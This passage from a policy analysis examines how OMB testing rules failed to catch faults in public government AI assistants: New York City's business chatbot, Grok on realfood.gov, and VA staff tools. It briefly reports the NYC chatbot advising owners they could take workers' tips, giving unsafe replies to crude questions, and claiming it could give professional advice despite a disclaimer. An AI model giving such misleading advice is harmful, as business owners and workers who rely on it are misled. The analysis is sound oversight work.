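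Even a test that revealed the failures might not have kept these tools offline. An agency must stop a high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices, so VA should have either tested the clinical use or suspended it. Once an agency has tested a use, it must stop only if it judges that it cannot properly mitigate the risks. The 2024 memo barred agencies from using AI that tested poorly, which would have given VA a firmer reason to hold back. It would have made no difference to New York or realfood.gov, because it too covered only AI that was a principal basis for a decision.

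### Thirty ordinary questions

The New York City Comptroller's auditors put the chatbot's accuracy at 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025, which means error rates of 7.3% to 15.2%. Suppose a tester had drawn 30 questions at random from those that users ask, and someone who knew the law had marked the answers. The chance of seeing at least one error would have been

$$1-(1-0.073)^{30}\approx 0.90$$

at the lower error rate and

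$$1-(1-0.152)^{30}\approx 0.99$$

at the higher one. On average, the tester would have seen between two and five errors.

These error rates date from 2025, after the city had moved to a stronger model and widened the chatbot's scope. The 2023 launch version was probably worse, but nobody has published its error rate. The auditors counted every unrecorded question as a failure, so their rates may be too high.

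The city's technology office, OTI, claimed 95% to 99% accuracy and "nearly zero hallucinations". At those rates, a 30-question test would have revealed at least one error only 26% to 79% of the time. At the auditors' error rates, the chance would have been 90% to 99%, or 79% to 97% if the marker had recognised only 70% of the errors.

A random draw might also have turned up a refusal to answer a question about trash but missed the errors about vouchers and tips. To find illegal advice, the city should have added questions on the rules its agencies enforce most often against businesses. Asking the voucher question once would probably have exposed the problem.

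Finding inconsistent replies takes a second round. Suppose one question in five is unstable, and the chatbot answers each unstable question correctly 80% of the time. Two tries at an unstable question then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so a question drawn at random shows a mismatch with probability 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064. Asking all 30 questions twice would reveal at least one mismatch with probability

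$$1-(1-0.064)^{30}\approx 0.86.$$

The second round is cheap, because a person can usually see that two answers disagree without knowing which is right.

### What each requirement would have caught

Testing is the only federal requirement that would probably have exposed the false answers before the public saw them. It works best on plain factual errors, such as the claim about tips, but what it finds also depends on which questions testers happen to ask. When Mullin gave Grok her age, height and weight, its protein recommendation was lower than the new guidelines'. The recommendation moved closer to them after she added that she did strength training four days a week. A tester who asked only as a regular gym-goer could have missed this conflict. Questions about meat might still have exposed a problem, because Grok's answers to Mullin included advice to limit red meat, while the site's food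 pyramid prominently features steak.

An impact assessment would have made each agency write down its tool's purpose. After the launch, a White House official told Nextgov/FCW that AI can "help people apply the dietary guidelines to their lives". If someone had written that beforehand, the obvious test would have been to ask the tool for advice and compare it with the guidelines. Whoever drafted the correct answers would also have noticed a tension within the site. Mullin notes that the site's scientific background document says adults already eat about one gram of protein per kilogram of body weight a day and suggests that deficiency is rare, while the guidelines recommend 1.2 to 1.6 grams.

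OMB also requires the assessment to support the expected benefit with metrics or analysis, "as compared to existing agency processes". New York would have had to compare the chatbot with its web pages or its 311 telephone staff. The independent reviewer is more likely to notice a missing test than a wrong answer. Even someone with no legal training could have read the city's one-page test summary and asked how many questions the testers had used. The reviewer cannot block a launch, though, because the comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official can sign anyway.

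Monitoring starts after launch, so it can shorten a failure but not prevent one. OMB wants monitoring to detect changes in how people use a system, which is what happened when clinicians started using an office chatbot. But the requirement covers only high-impact AI. VA had classified its chat tools as not high-impact, so nobody had to watch for the clinical use that would have changed that classification.

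User feedback would have caught some of New York's refusals but little of its illegal advice, because users who did not know the law could not recognise it. The city offered a five-star form with room for comments, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In July and August 2025, 19 of the 70 people who used the buttons rated the answer unhelpful, according to the New York City Comptroller.

Vendor documents would probably have caught none of the five failures, since general benchmarks don't test a model on New York's rules on cash or the prompts VA staff wrote. The extra disclosures that OMB lets agencies request are slightly more relevant. They include accuracy scores on ambiguous questions and features that make a model cite its sources, which might have helped in New York, where the chatbot often gave no links. For realfood.gov, the government never said whether it had a contract, so it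 may have had no right to any vendor documents.

The neutrality terms would not have helped either, because none of the failures was partisan. The truth-seeking principle in the same terms covers a false statement about tips, but someone has to find the statement first. On realfood.gov, that principle could even have been used to defend Grok's advice to limit red meat. The advice contradicted the site that had sent the visitor to Grok, but it matched the advice of major health organizations and so arguably met the requirement for "scientific inquiry".

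### Assistants that only give information

The "principal basis" condition lets agencies leave these assistants untested, even though OMB's own description of AI risk fits them well. A closing section of M-25-21 lists the ways AI can cause harm, starting with "inaccurate or misleading" outputs. The list includes cases where AI "merely informs" a decision and cases where nobody can readily tell that a decision took place. One example is a restaurant owner reading that he may take his workers' tips. But this section only explains risk, and the duty to test depends on the narrower "principal basis" definition.

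The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* used a broader test. It applied to systems with "the potential to meaningfully impact" people, as Friedler and Selbst point out, and its examples of critical services included "non-deceptive information about goods and services". That wording would probably have covered both New York's chatbot and the realfood.gov question box, whoever made the final decision. OMB narrowed the test when it drew on the *Blueprint* for binding policy in 2024 and kept the narrower version in 2025.

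The narrow test is defensible because almost anything an agency publishes could meaningfully affect someone, even a search box that ranks the wrong page first. If officials had to assess every such tool, they would soon treat the work as a formality. Under the "principal basis" condition, a small number of reviewers can focus on systems that can deny someone a benefit or a job.

Unlike a search box, an assistant writes the statement itself, and the agency publishes it before anyone has read it. Most agencies would have a specialist check a leaflet on tips before printing it, but under the current definition they can skip that check when a model writes a new answer for every reader.

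Another possible safeguard is the Information Quality Act, under which agencies set quality standards for what they publish and people can request corrections. OMB cites its 2019 memo on the Act and tells agencies to follow existing standards on information dissemination "where applicable," but it is unclear whether an assistant's answers count as published information. Even if they do, a correction would come too late for anyone who had already relied on the wrong answer.

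Agencies can apply the high-impact label broadly, as VA did with its voice bot, but an agency in a hurry can withhold the label with little risk of being challenged.

### Hindsight, paperwork, delay and warnings

The 30-question calculation avoids hindsight because it assumes a random draw of questions and uses none of the examples newspapers published. On realfood.gov, the slogan "We are ending the war on protein" made protein an obvious first subject to test. VA also had a warning in July 2023, when its own technology office wrote that generative AI "introduces new risks and unknown consequences" that could harm veterans' safety, as VA OIG notes.

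The hindsight objection is stronger for the unsafe answers. Nobody could have been expected to list the exact questions 404 Media asked, and other crude questions might have drawn milder replies. At most, one can say that a competent tester would have tried some crude questions.

Mandatory tests could also produce paperwork instead of evidence, like the Justice Department's blanket "None" under key risks in the 2024 inventory. But under the same rule, VA wrote in an entry quoted by Friedler and Selbst that clinicians might over-rely on its suicide-risk model, that coroners might have misclassified some of the deaths in its data, and that the model's performance was "degrading over time". Friedler and Selbst conclude that the memos will work only as well as each administration chooses to enforce them, helped by outside pressure.

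Requiring officials to report numbers would make empty compliance harder. An official can write "None" without quite lying, but an auditor can check a claim like "30 questions, four wrong" by asking to see the answers. Someone still has to follow up. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City had only partly implemented recommendations that the state comptroller made in 2023, after finding "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI.

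When a tool works, delaying it deprives people of its benefits. Will reports that a State Department official estimated the department's internal chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average. The loss is modest for a small public assistant. New York's chatbot received about 35 questions a day in mid-2025, so a two-week delay would have withheld roughly 500 answers. At the error rates the auditors found, between 35 and 75 of those would have been wrong, and owners could have used the city's web pages in the meantime. Delaying a busier service withholds more good answers, but launching it untested also spreads more bad ones.

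In a memo meant to speed up the use of AI, OPM told agencies that a high-impact label "is not a prohibition on adoption", according to FedScoop.

Warnings are the weakest substitute for testing. After New York strengthened its disclaimer, the chatbot still told reporters that they could use it for professional business advice. If half of all users check an answer, and four in five of those who check a wrong one find the error, 60% of wrong answers would still mislead users. On realfood.gov, the text beside the box promised "real answers", nearly the opposite of a warning. A disclaimer is useful for the errors that remain after testing, but it doesn't show the agency how many there are.

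### Possible repairs and their costs

The most useful change would be to require a short test of every assistant that an agency offers to the public, whether or not the agency considers it high-impact. Testers would take 30 questions from real calls and searches, ask each one twice, and add 20 off-topic or harmful requests. The agency would publish the number of questions and failures, and the qualifications of the people who marked the answers.

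A 300-question test with two specialists takes an estimated 240 hours, so 30 questions would take about 24. Comparing the second round of answers with the first, at five minutes each, adds two and a half hours. The off-topic requests add less than two hours at the same pace. The total is about 28 hours, or roughly $1,800 to $2,600 at Tech Force salaries before overheads. Most agencies could afford that, but finding the people may be harder. Will reports that an Agriculture Department official told a Washington conference that his agency lacks the resources and contract support to keep a person checking AI's work. A one-time test takes far less work than constant supervision, but it needs the same few specialists.

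This test could reveal that an assistant is faulty, but passing it would not show that the assistant is reliable. If an agency could launch with at most one wrong answer out of 30, an assistant with an error rate of 7.3% would still pass about 35% of the time, and one with a rate of 15.2% would pass about 5% of the time. An assistant with an error rate of 1% would fail about 4% of the time. Requiring a response to each error would therefore make more sense than setting a pass mark. The agency would either fix the fault and test again with new questions, or publish its reasons for launching anyway.

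Publication alone may not be enough. New York kept its chatbot online for almost two years after its errors became public. OMB could restore the 2024 clause against using AI that tests poorly, extend it to public assistants, and have each agency set its own error limit before the test. This would add almost no work for the testers, but it would give agencies less freedom, since an official might have to miss a promised launch date.

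Replacing "principal basis" with the *Blueprint*'s broader wording would bring public assistants under all seven minimum practices. That would be expensive for a tool that answers questions about parking permits, and it would give agencies more reason to argue about how their tools are labeled. Canada's system of scored questionnaires could be a middle course. According to Friedler and Selbst, approval of the riskiest systems rises from an assistant deputy minister to the head of the department and finally to the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB. But departments can lower their scores by reporting safeguards that do not necessarily make the answers more accurate.

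A rule for public assistants would not have helped VA, whose tools serve staff. A rule for staff tools could require an agency to test a task when it approves a general tool for sensitive data, or when it learns that staff are sharing prompts for a task on OMB's high-impact list. VA OIG notes that federal guides on the safety of electronic health records already call for "real-world testing and monitoring with local data". Checking 25 notes from the most popular prompt, at 20 minutes each, would take one clinician about eight hours.

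OMB could cover cases like realfood.gov by treating any question box on an official page as the agency's own assistant, no matter who runs the model. The agency would then have to spend the 28 hours on testing or remove the box. Removing it might be better, because xAI can change its public service at any time, which could make the test out of date.

An agency would also need to repeat any of these tests after a significant modification, which OMB defines as one that makes earlier evaluations misleading. New York's change of model and its expansion to 311 content would probably both qualify. Re-marking 30 answers and settling disagreements takes about 11.5 hours. Without a retest, a 2023 test of GPT-3.5 would have been the city's only pre-launch evidence for a chatbot that had been running on GPT-4 for well over a year.

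New York would have to adopt such a rule itself. The City Council could add it to the February 2026 bill on public reviews of new digital services, and have the city employees who enforce the relevant laws grade the answers.
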